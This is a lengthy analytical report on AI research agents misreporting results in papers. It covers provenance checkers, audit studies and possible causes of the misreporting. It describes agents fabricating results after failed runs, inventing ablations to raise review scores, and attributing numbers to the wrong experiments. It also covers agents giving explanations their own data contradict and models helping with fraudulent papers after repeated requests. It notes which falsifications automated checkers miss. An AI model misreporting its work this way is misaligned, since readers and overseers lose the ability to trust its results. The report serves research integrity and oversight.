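Requiring full logs and code would address more of the misreporting described so far than any checklist would. Text logs need little storage, but NeurIPS limits supplementary files to 100 MB, which is too small for many datasets and trained models. NeurIPS also recognizes in its code guidelines that some experiments need special hardware or commercial software that a reviewer may not have.

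Confidentiality is more difficult. NeurIPS reviews papers without revealing the authors' names, but an agent's logs may be full of user names, folder names and links that identify a laboratory. They can also contain passwords or access tokens, like the one an agent committed to its repository in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Someone has to remove all of these, and the reviewer has to trust that they removed nothing else. Patients may also not have agreed to let outsiders see their medical data.

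The NeurIPS handbook also forbids reviewers to share submitted code with any language model the conference has not approved. This protects authors' unpublished work but prevents reviewers from using an outside model to search long logs, so the conference would have to provide one. NeurIPS (2026) has built a language-model interface into its reviewing site to study how reviewers use such a model, in an experiment that randomly assigns them to work with or without it. The same kind of interface could give an approved model access to code and logs.

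Reviewers' time is the most serious limit. Members of Kirgis's team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs from a few projects, which no volunteer reviewer could do for every paper. Meanwhile, papers are becoming cheap to produce. The *Scientific American* article "An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready" reports that The AI Scientist took about 15 hours and an estimated $140 to write a passable paper. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told the magazine that AI-written papers would probably "make things much worse" for reviewers.

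A workable rule could require authors who used a research agent to keep the full logs and code and hand them over on request, while the conference audited only a random sample of accepted papers and any that had drawn specific doubts. If an audit took ten hours, checking 5% of 1,000 accepted papers would take 500 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for all of them. Most misreports would still get through, but authors would know that their paper might be audited, and the logs and code would be available if a reader raised a question later. Programs could reduce the work further by matching reported numbers to result files, leaving people to judge whether each number describes the right experiment.

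## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

Psychologists used programs to check published numbers years before AI agents wrote papers. Because authors rarely shared their data, these programs could only test whether the numbers within an article were consistent with one another.

### What statcheck and GRIM can find

A program called statcheck checks the p-values in an article. It converts the article to plain text and looks for test results in the American Psychological Association's standard format. It then recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and compares the result with the reported value.

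Statcheck also allows for rounding. A t statistic of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.055, so "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" looks wrong. But the 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and the top of that range gives p = 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and found readable test results in 16,695. About half of these had at least one inconsistent p-value, and in 12.9% an inconsistency changed whether a result counted as significant. Such changes were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%), which could mean authors or journals favor significant results.

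When the numbers in a reported result are inconsistent, Statcheck cannot identify which one is wrong. In "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001", for example, the p-value may be correct and the F-value may have a misplaced decimal point (1.203 instead of 12.03). Statcheck also skips most tables, and it found only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand from 49 papers.

The GRIM test uses simple arithmetic, which can be done on a calculator, to check whether a reported mean is possible for the sample size. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, the total is a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A reported mean of 3.47 is therefore impossible. With 100 or more people, possible means are at most 0.01 apart, so any mean reported to two decimals passes. Brown and Heathers (2017) report in *The GRIM Test* that they could apply the test to 71 of 260 psychology articles,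 and that 36 of the 71 seemed to contain at least one impossible mean.

Neither statcheck nor GRIM can detect a result from the wrong experiment if its numbers are consistent with each other. If an agent copies a t statistic, its degrees of freedom and its p-value from the wrong comparison, they will still pass statcheck. GRIM only applies to averages of whole numbers, so it cannot check the error of a simulation, for example.

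### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that searches the agent's result files for the source of each reported number. They tested it on papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of 135 follow-up papers. The program uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files.

The program first extracts numerical claims from the paper's source text. It takes numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, but skips those with only one significant digit because they would match too many unrelated values. It also skips whole numbers, since most are counts or years, so it can't detect a wrong number of training epochs or seeds. With each number, it stores the surrounding 160 characters or, for a number in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

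Next, the program indexes the numbers in the result files and logs, except for bulk data such as lists of more than 20 numbers, since summary results rarely come from there. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It stores each number with its context, such as the labels that lead to it in a data file or the rest of its line in a log.

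The program then finds all entries that round to the reported number at its printed precision. A reported 0.8749 matches 0.87487 but not 0.87481. For percentages, it also tries each entry multiplied by 100, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

There may be dozens of matches, so the program scores each one by the words it shares with the claim. Let C be the set of content words around the claim, and E the set of words in the entry's context and file path. The score is

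s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words that appear in both sets and |C ∪ E| is the number that appear in at least one. If the claim has 12 words, the entry has 8, and they share 4, there are 16 different words in total and the score is 4/√(16 × 12) ≈ 0.29. The claim's overall score, S, is that of its best match.

In a file full of similar results with similar labels, a false value could also get a high score. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The words around the claim stay the same. The program then calculates

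p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / 11

and certifies the claim if S ≥ 0.12 and p ≤ 0.1. If no decoy scores as high as the reported number, p is 1/11 ≈ 0.09. A single decoy that does so raises it to 2/11 ≈ 0.18, so the reported number has to beat all ten. The program calls a claim "untraced" if it has no match outside bulk data, and "unattributed" if it has a match but fails either condition.

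The threshold for shared words is low. In the example with 12 and 8 words, two shared words would be enough, since 2/√(18 × 12) ≈ 0.14.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues give two examples. In one, the claim is that a quantity called half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match, and the better one, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", has the value 0.87487. It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certifies the claim.

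The other claim gives 0.1000 as the result of an encoder that processes raw sensor data. This number matches 24 entries, but the best match is a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the program does not certify the claim. The score is 0.01 below the threshold, but the researchers set the threshold before anyone labelled the claims, so they did not choose it to fit this case. A person who checked both claims by hand reached the same conclusions as the program.

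### Misattributed or invented?

For a broader test, the researchers hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers without seeing the program's verdicts. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result, while 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else and 6 were not in the files.

So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) came from the wrong source. The researchers had deliberately included extra certified claims in the sample, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. These are some of the cases:

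| What the paper reported | Where the number was |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the baseline |
| Relative error of 0.045 | The standard deviation of a different ablation run |
| Error of 0.144 for a control experiment | The result of a different method |
| Overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents typically did the work and then reported some results under the wrong experiment. The last row points to a problem with this conclusion, because the 1.57 in the log line is a duration, while the agent reported 1.57 as an overhead multiplier. The match is probably a coincidence, in which case the source of the reported number is unknown.

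Coincidences like this are common because the result files contain so many values. When the researchers searched the files for decoys, which are wrong by design, 87% matched a value in them. At that rate, about 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers would have matched even if the agents had invented them all, which is almost exactly the 47 that the researchers found.

The labels therefore don't rule out that agents invented many of these numbers. The best evidence for misattribution is that most of the matches were closely related results, such as the baseline's score or a single seed's score reported as an average, and only a few were unrelated lines. But related results are also more likely to have similar values by chance. The researchers could measure how often chance matches occur by mixing decoys into the claims and labelling them without knowing which were real.

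A number can be missing from the files without being invented. Of the six not found, some came from earlier literature, some were apparently calculated during writing and never saved, and some had no obvious source. For example, an agent whose files contain errors of 0.40 and 0.35 can correctly report a 12.5% reduction even though no file contains 12.5.

The labels are fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled the same 48 claims and agreed on 45. Before that comparison, one of them had changed four labels after a check with an AI assistant showed that they broke the written rules. Without those changes, the two would have agreed on 41. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier claims, 15 labels stayed the same and five moved towards "wrong source", so the original labels may have been slightly too generous to the agents.

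### What the checker accepts

This table compares the checker with simpler versions of itself and with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, on the 211 labelled claims:

| Method | Traceable claims accepted (of 158) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 | 87% |
| Shared words only | 95 | 8 | 19% |
| Full checker | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |
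| Language model | about 150 | 19 | not tested |

Searching for the number alone is almost useless, because it accepted 87% of the unsupported claims in one part of the sample and 95% in the other. The full checker certified 85 claims, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. Those 78 include 27 of the 29 certified claims from papers the researchers held out for a final test.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the words. The decoy test did not make certified claims more likely to be traceable, and it removed 17 correct certifications. It does protect against an invented number that happens to be close to a real result with a suitable label, which matters if agents invent numbers.

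The checker certified 49% of the traceable claims in the sample, but the sample included extra certified claims, and correcting for them lowers the rate to about a third. Readers can therefore conclude little about a number from the checker's failure to certify it. An estimated 57% of the uncertified claims were traceable in the papers kept back for the final test, and 72% in the others. The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 18, it ranked a different entry above the right one. In 13, the right entry had slightly too few words in common with the claim, usually because the sentence reported several numbers. In the other six, decoys matched equally well.

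The language model received the same instructions as the human labellers, along with the three best-matching entries for each claim. It accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, compared with the checker's 7, but it also accepted nearly twice as many traceable claims. The checker was about 3.7 times as likely to accept a traceable claim as an unsupported one, and the model was about 2.6 times as likely. The checker's approval is therefore stronger evidence that a claim is traceable, but the difference is smaller than the counts of 19 and 7 suggest.

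The two work best together. Among the claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable, compared with 80% of the claims that only the language model accepted. An editor could accept the claims that both approved and have people check the rest.

### The case of Claude Opus 5.5

The researchers also ran the checker on all 135 papers, and it produced results for 99 of them, covering 14,577 numbers. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% of the numbers from each of the other seven agents.

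Claude Opus 5.5 was in the low group, with 14%. This is surprising because the benchmark's AI judge had rated it about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the eight Claude Opus 5.5 papers that the checker finished checking, the judge had marked 93% of the integrity criteria as met.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge looked mainly at headline numbers, since only about 2.4 criteria per paper covered tracing numbers, and that Claude Opus 5.5 may get headline numbers right but be less careful with others. When they read 14 of its uncertified claims, they found some traceable numbers in crowded sentences and some numbers that the agent had calculated while writing but not saved.

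Another possibility is that the checker works less well on this agent's papers. The researchers argue that it finds the same share of traceable numbers whichever agent wrote the paper, because in the labelled sample it certified 50% of the traceable numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers and 49% of those in other agents' papers. But it certified 76% of all the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, which would be impossible if it found only half of the traceable ones. It must find a larger share in those papers, perhaps because the files have clearer labels or the sentences are simpler.

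GPT-6 Astra's papers averaged 28 checkable numbers each, and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 151. If reporting more results also made sentences more crowded, the checker would have missed more of the numbers. Labelling a few hundred of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers by hand would show how much of the gap this explains.

The checker ran out of time or storage on 31 papers, mainly those with the largest result files, and the sample includes only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers. All the papers come from one benchmark in the computational sciences, and the method works only on result files that a program can read as text.

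### Recording the links during the research

A system can also record where its claims come from as it works, so nobody has to search for the sources afterwards. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent, XCIENTIST, that does this. It stores the passages from earlier papers that motivated an idea and divides the proposed method into components. Before each experimental stage, it writes a contract listing the comparisons and files the stage must produce, and a separate validator checks them.

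The code must include a way to switch off each component, and the plan must include an ablation for each one. If an ablation is missing, the project can't get full validation. The validator looks for result files and does not accept a written summary, which should make it harder for an agent to invent an ablation, as the writing agent in Miyai and colleagues' system did.

When XCIENTIST writes its report, an auditor checks the settings and function names against the code, and the claims against the results and cited papers. The system revises the draft until the auditor scores it above 90 out of 100, for up to three rounds. Wang and colleagues caution that a high score does not guarantee that every claim is correct.

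Claim drift is an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. In one project, XCIENTIST was supposed to improve an existing traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but the first version it built replaced the model altogether. A paper on that version would have shown claim drift if it had presented the result as the effect of an added correction instead of describing the replacement.

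Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other systems on three research tasks, checking claims about earlier literature, about what the system had implemented, and about the experimental results. XCIENTIST had the lowest drift rate in all nine comparisons, between 3.6% and 16.7%. However, this rate counts claims that the auditor could not verify as well as confirmed mismatches, and most of the difference came from the unverified claims. Adding up the published counts separates the two:

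| System | Claims checked | Mismatches, first audit | Unverified, first audit | Mismatches after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) | 4 (1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (1%) | 56 (50%) | 9 (8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5%) | 65 (59%) | 16 (14%) |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (6%) | 51 (42%) | 23 (19%) |

(A claim that needed more than one kind of check counts more than once.)

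In the first audit, XCIENTIST had about the same rate of confirmed mismatches as EvoScientist. GPT-6 Astra then re-examined all 198 unverified claims with access to the web and found support for 135 of them. It also found 34 new mismatches in the other three systems' claims, but only one in XCIENTIST's. XCIENTIST therefore seems to make fewer errors as well as keep better records.

That conclusion is tentative, because XCIENTIST's developers ran the comparison and each system made different claims. People also reviewed 20 of the records and changed six labels, five of them after finding files the automated audit had not used.

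### Preregistered audits of results, data and code

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a system in which a language model from one company writes the work and a model from another company audits it. Ordinary programs check whatever they can. Dong registered the hypotheses and rules for each study before making any model calls. In these studies the auditor was an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and most of the faults were planted:

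| Material | Auditor | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that conflict with the files | Source-tracing program | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
| Results falsified consistently | Source-tracing program | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Results falsified consistently | Language model, 4 readings | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables | Rule-based program | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data tables | Language model, 4 readings | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
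| Data tables | Either of the two | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Scientific code | Language model, 1 reading | 62% of 81 | 20% of 150 |
| Scientific code | Language model, 8 readings | 73% of 81 | 36% of 150 |

In the results study, every number in a report came with a file name and the passage it was taken from. The program compared the number with that passage, so it did not have to search for a source. It caught every report that conflicted with its results file or log. But when Dong wrote the same false number into the log, the results file and the report, the program did not detect it.

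The language model caught most of these fabrications by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated that a result should be 1, but the reported value was 1000. Two of its 23 detections relied on wrong calculations. Of its 12 flags on supposedly clean items, 8 identified mistakes Dong had made when building the items, and the other 4 were wrong.

The program scored perfectly on conflicting results, but it may not catch every misattribution. If an agent correctly quoted the baseline's log line but presented the number as the new method's score, the number would still match the quoted passage. Dong did plant some values from the wrong test case, but these conflicted with the log.

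In data tables, the program and the language model caught different faults. The program, which applied rules based on each table's description, caught duplicated rows and impossible negative values. The language model was better at catching mixed units and swapped columns. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 as impossible for atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres. It missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which some of the values to be predicted had been shuffled between rows.

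The choice of model mattered a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the code for the other studies, also audited the data tables and flagged 67 of the 140 clean ones. Many of the problems it reported were missing columns or wrong row counts that the file contradicted.

The code study used programs with natural errors. In an earlier version, the task description covered a whole scientific problem, although each program solved only one step. After eight readings, the auditor had flagged 88% of the faulty programs but also 69% of the correct ones. When the description gave the step as the task, these rates fell to the 73% and 36% in the table.

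If 20 of 100 programs were faulty, one reading would catch about 12 of them and raise 16 false alarms. Eight readings would catch about 15 and raise 29. Whether catching three more faulty programs is worth 13 more false alarms depends on how much work it takes to check each alarm.

These figures come from small programs and tables. Only language models rated the auditor's findings, and one of the raters was the agent that had run the studies.

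### What tracing cannot establish

A number can come from the run that the paper names, and the experiment can still be flawed. The workshop paper by The AI Scientist could have passed a perfect provenance check even though its training and test data overlapped by 57%. Rerunning the code would not have exposed the problem either, because the same overlap would have produced much the same score.

Tracing also does not show what the paper left out, such as weaker runs or the temperature of a reaction. The check starts with the numbers in the paper, so it would not lead to a run that the paper never mentions.

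To find omitted runs, a program would have to list every run in the record and check whether the paper accounts for each one. Someone would still have to decide which omissions matter, since no paper can report every test run and crash. The list would also miss any run that isn't in the record. If the agent can delete its own files, the software that starts the experiments would have to keep a separate log that the agent can't edit.

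## Why AI write-ups depart from the record

A program can show that a number in a paper came from the wrong run, but not why the agent reported it. Researchers have blamed failed experiments, lost context, rewards for polished papers, a tendency to please the user, and the ambitions of the people and companies who publish the results. They also disagree about whether any of this misreporting is deception.

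### Made-up results after a failed run

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong et al., 2025) contains 201 open-ended research tasks based on the topics of machine-learning workshops. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for ten of these tasks. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. Other papers cite this as a rate of 80%, but with ten tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

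An AI judge with access to the code and logs flagged the eight cases. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, noticed some implausible numbers. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, not 0.65. Chen and colleagues traced one case through the logs and found that the agent had failed to run the experiment and generated simulated results instead. They write that the agent often did this after errors such as missing software, and that it continued even when told not to fabricate results. They do not say how many of the eight cases began with such an error.

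*MLR-Bench* hypothesizes that Claude Code had learned to put complete, error-free output ahead of correct output. Some cases may have a more ordinary explanation. Programmers often make a script fall back on dummy data if a file won't load, so that they can test the rest of it. If an agent does this and the real dataset never downloads, the script still finishes and saves a score that looks like any other. In *MLR-Bench*, a separate writing stage started from a report, figures and a log of commands, so the model that presented the results as real may have lacked information about where they came from.

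Newer agents rarely invent whole results, although some models in the AutoResearch study still did. More often, they run an experiment and then describe it wrongly, as in *Into the Unknown*. Ding and colleagues survey recent benchmarks in which agents try to rediscover the findings of a published paper they cannot see. The top agents pass between a few percent and about 20% of the time, and they repeatedly depart from the experimental protocol or make claims that do not match their evidence.

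### Losing track of a long project

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long project it has to rely on notes and summaries. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a report by Dhruv Trehan's team, describes agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code that pursued four research ideas. The agents lost track of earlier decisions and gave baselines entirely different settings from those in the plan. When writing one paper, the agent never opened the early project files, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no explanation of why they were run.

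The agents also simplified their methods when something went wrong. In one project, training kept timing out, and the agent ended up using a much more basic method instead of the intended planner, which would have searched a tree of possible actions. If an agent then writes the methods section from the original plan, the paper will describe a planner that the agent never tested.

Three of the four ideas failed, and the team observed these problems without counting them. It added a log of decisions at the end of each session but did not measure whether this helped. Miyai and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that detailed summaries of the experiments did more to prevent invented results than an instruction not to invent them.

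If lost context were the main cause, longer projects should produce less faithful papers. *Into the Unknown* reports this pattern, but almost all of the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for which agent did the work and which problem it was given. However, running time is a poor measure of lost context, because an agent that waits nine hours for a simulation reads very little in that time. The number of times the agent had to compress its notes would be a better measure.

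Forgetting also can't easily explain errors that mostly favor the agent's method, since a forgetful agent should sometimes overstate a baseline's results too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values directly from result files, instead of retyping them, would remove most of the misattribution they found. That would prevent copying errors, but an agent could still insert a value from the wrong file.

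### Rewards for looking finished

An agent can receive such rewards during training or, as Agent Laboratory does, while revising a paper to raise its review score. The best evidence that these rewards can cause misreporting comes from Miyai and colleagues' system, whose writing agent raised its score by making up ablations.

Whether inventing an ablation raises a paper's expected review score depends on how often the reviewer notices. Suppose a paper scores 5 out of 10 if it discloses that an ablation is missing. With an invented ablation, it scores 7 if the reviewer believes it and 1 if not. If the reviewer catches the invention with probability p, the expected score is 7(1 − p) + p = 7 − 6p, which is more than 5 whenever p is below 1/3. A reviewer who can't see the logs may well catch fewer than a third of invented ablations. Ding and colleagues cite a test in which language-model judges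 were less than 55% accurate and were weakest at verifying evidence.

Developers could build the same incentive into training. Chen and colleagues suggest using their judge's scores as feedback for future research agents. The judge reads code as well as papers, which makes it safer than one that reads only the text. But when agents carried out whole projects, the judge gave their papers about 7.6 out of 10 for clarity and about 3.7 for soundness. A training score that averaged the two would partly reward clear accounts of unsound experiments.

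Trehan's team suspects that training already has an effect of this kind. Its agents reported "successful hypothesis validation" when the average error was exactly zero, which almost always means the program is broken. The team attributes this to training that rewards models for being agreeable and helpful instead of skeptical, but this is a guess because the team did not compare models with different training.

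Agents can also report failures, as those in Kirgis and colleagues' study did when their ideas didn't work. In Trehan's project, the only idea that led to a publication produced a negative result, though people had to tone down the claims. A direct test would have the same agent write for two reviewers, one that reads only the paper and one that also reads the logs, and compare how many results the agent invents for each.

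### Doing what the user wants

A model may also produce false results because someone asks for them. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, tested 13 language models for this. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that they used five classes of request, ranked by malice, from an amateur asking where to post ideas about gravity to a user wanting to submit garbage papers under a competitor's name.

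GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. In longer exchanges, where the user replied with phrases such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with at least some requests. Grok-4 initially resisted some of the prompts, but in one instance it wrote a machine-learning paper with invented benchmark results when asked for one. The Claude models resisted repeated requests the most, and versions of Grok and early versions of GPT resisted them the least.

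Claude Code designed and ran most of the test, and one of the two organizers works for Anthropic, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the comparison between companies. Another language model judged the answers, and the results have not been peer reviewed. Answers also counted as "helping" if they gave information that the user could use to commit the fraud without the model. Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4.6 used a stricter criterion, counting only content that someone could use fraudulently. Opus 4.6 produced such content about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3.

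These tests have little bearing on Schwartz's project or *Into the Unknown*, where nobody asked for false results. The finding about repeated requests is more relevant. If a scientist keeps asking why a curve isn't smooth yet, a model that gives in to repeated requests may treat the question as an instruction to smooth it, even though the scientist isn't asking for fraud. Schwartz noticed something similar when Claude eventually gave him the answers he seemed to want.

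### Pressure to publish

Researchers had reasons to exaggerate long before AI agents existed. The research-integrity specialist Elisabeth Bik has said that "intense publish-or-perish incentives" would lead some people to ask AI to fabricate results. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) cites a 42% rise in submissions to one journal since the launch of ChatGPT. That rise doesn't show that a larger share of the submitted results is false.

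arXiv now bans authors for a year if a submission proves that they did not check what a language model wrote. According to 404 Media, one example of such proof is a leftover note that the data in a table are "illustrative" and that the author should fill in the real numbers. The rule gives authors a reason to read their papers before submitting them. But it catches a placeholder only if the note is still there, and an author who deletes the note and keeps the numbers will probably escape.

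### The enzyme announcement

Companies that sell AI models benefit when those models make discoveries. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The company's scientists had asked agents to search DNA databases for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, selected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these to 20.

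One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for one of the enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART and wrote that Claude had found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeating pattern and an additional protein.

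Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had studied the same systems for four years and had found the array and the protein more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He gave Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes while using it for work. His group had also analysed the same public RNA data that Anthropic's agents later used, and had shared the findings with Claude.

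Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic answered that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system.

Mestre's claim to have been first has good support. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others had known about the systems for years. The idea that Claude used his work has much less support. Mestre says he cannot be sure and that "coincidences happen". NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence for it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable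 but distinct system. If so, several groups were working close to the same discovery.

Both sides could therefore be right about the facts they know best. Mestre's group may have found the system first, and Claude may have found it again without his data. But Anthropic also wrote that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own", and readers can't check this claim because its scientists didn't publish the exact prompts. The prompts and the agents' logs would show how much people had guided the search. They would not rule out help from the training data, since a model can use something it has learned without mentioning it. To rule that out, someone would have to search the training data for Mestre's drafts.

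Anthropic had a lot to gain from the announcement. It was preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and Amodei cited the discovery to the UN Security Council the same day. He suggested it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, although outside experts said the results did not demonstrate gene editing. Yet Anthropic stated that the system's function is unknown, and Amodei called the finding preliminary. The incentive shows more in what the company emphasized than in any false statement. Mestre has an interest too, since he could lose credit for years of unpublished work.

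### Carelessness or deception

Schwartz called the altered uncertainty band cheating, and Lee and colleagues called most of the papers they tested dishonest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret such failures differently. They argue that fabrication is a question of intent and calls for sanctions, whereas misattribution, which they consider more typical, calls for better record-keeping, such as clearly labeled result files. They compare misattribution to the statistical errors in human papers, which they describe as mostly inadvertent.

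The type of error doesn't show whether it was deliberate, though. An agent could deliberately present the baseline's good score as its own method's, and it could invent a number by accident, as with the dummy data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models strategically misreported their own actions under pressure. That work shows that deception is possible, but not that it happened in these papers.

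Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that AI agents sometimes defended their results with explanations their own data contradicted. The agents used a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice to find out whether photon arrival times can distinguish two kinds of particles, muons and electrons. One good measure for telling them apart is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. The agents gave such contradicted explanations in four of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini models.

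Three of the Claude agents defined "early" light relative to the length of each event, as the first 20–25% of the time between the first and last photon. These are the average shares in their data:

| Measure of early light | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20–25% of the event | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First 20–25% of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |

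The agents concluded from the results at 10 m that light from electrons has a sharper leading edge, but the last row shows the opposite. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late photons stretched the event, and its first quarter included most of the light. The measure did separate the particles at 10 m, but not for the reason the agents gave, and it stopped working at 25 m.

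None of the three agents had calculated the last row, so they can't have hidden it. This looks like a failure to test an explanation. In the other four cases, the contradiction was already in the agent's table, which is more suspicious but could still mean the agent never compared the table with its text.

One of those four agents had also been told in a misleading briefing that electrons produce a larger share of early light. The agent tested this claim and rejected it, as did the other four agents given that briefing. It then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and claimed that muon light inherently spreads over 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own figure at 10 m was 6.73 nanoseconds. Eulig concludes that an agent can respond honestly to evidence at one step and not at the next. However, the briefing had also recommended this measure on the grounds that the spread is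 larger for muons, which is true at some distances. The agent may have been following the user's suggestion where the data did not clearly rule it out.

Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation under conditions that the agent did not use to justify its claim. This flagged four of the seven cases, and recalculating the better measure flagged the other three. But Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes alone, so they may do less well on new cases. The checks also show only that an explanation is wrong, not why the agent gave it. Eulig writes in one place that the stated reasoning faithfully reflects how the agent reached its answer, but acknowledges in the limitations section that nobody verified this.

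### Evidence that could separate them

One way to look for deception is to ask the agent the same question when it has nothing to gain. Suppose its paper reports 90% recall at a threshold of 0.5, but the log shows 70%. A researcher could restore the agent to its state just before writing and ask neutrally for the recall at 0.5. If it reliably answers 70%, it had the right information and wrote something else, which comes close to the definition of lying in the MASK benchmark. If it answers 90%, it was probably mistaken. Letting the agent reread the log would spoil the test, because it might correct an honest mistake and then appear to have lied.

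The direction of the errors can also help explain them. If copying errors are equally likely to help or hurt a method, the chance that at least 15 of 20 will help it is about 2%. A search that keeps the best-scoring attempts also produces flattering errors, so the count should include only mistakes made while writing the report. A better test would give the agent two copies of the same project with the methods' labels swapped, so that a misattribution that flatters the new method in one copy hurts it in the other. A careless agent should make the same mistakes in both copies, while one that slants its reports toward the new method would make mainly the flattering ones. But a bias learned in training could also produce mainly flattering mistakes, without any intention to mislead.

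Having a program insert every number with the correct label would provide further evidence about the cause of false claims. If the claims disappeared, the problem was probably record-keeping. Miyai and colleagues' work suggests that only some would disappear, because after a program took over the ablation tables, their system still described experiments it had never run.

An agent's written reasoning is the evidence that needs the most care, because a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its answer. The InnovationEval transcripts show that the agents knew they were choosing among runs, so forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation. The agent in the AutoResearch energy project left the 22.4% improvement in its abstract even though it had written in its self-review that its baseline was "almost certainly broken". That admission suggests it wasn't trying to deceive its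 readers.
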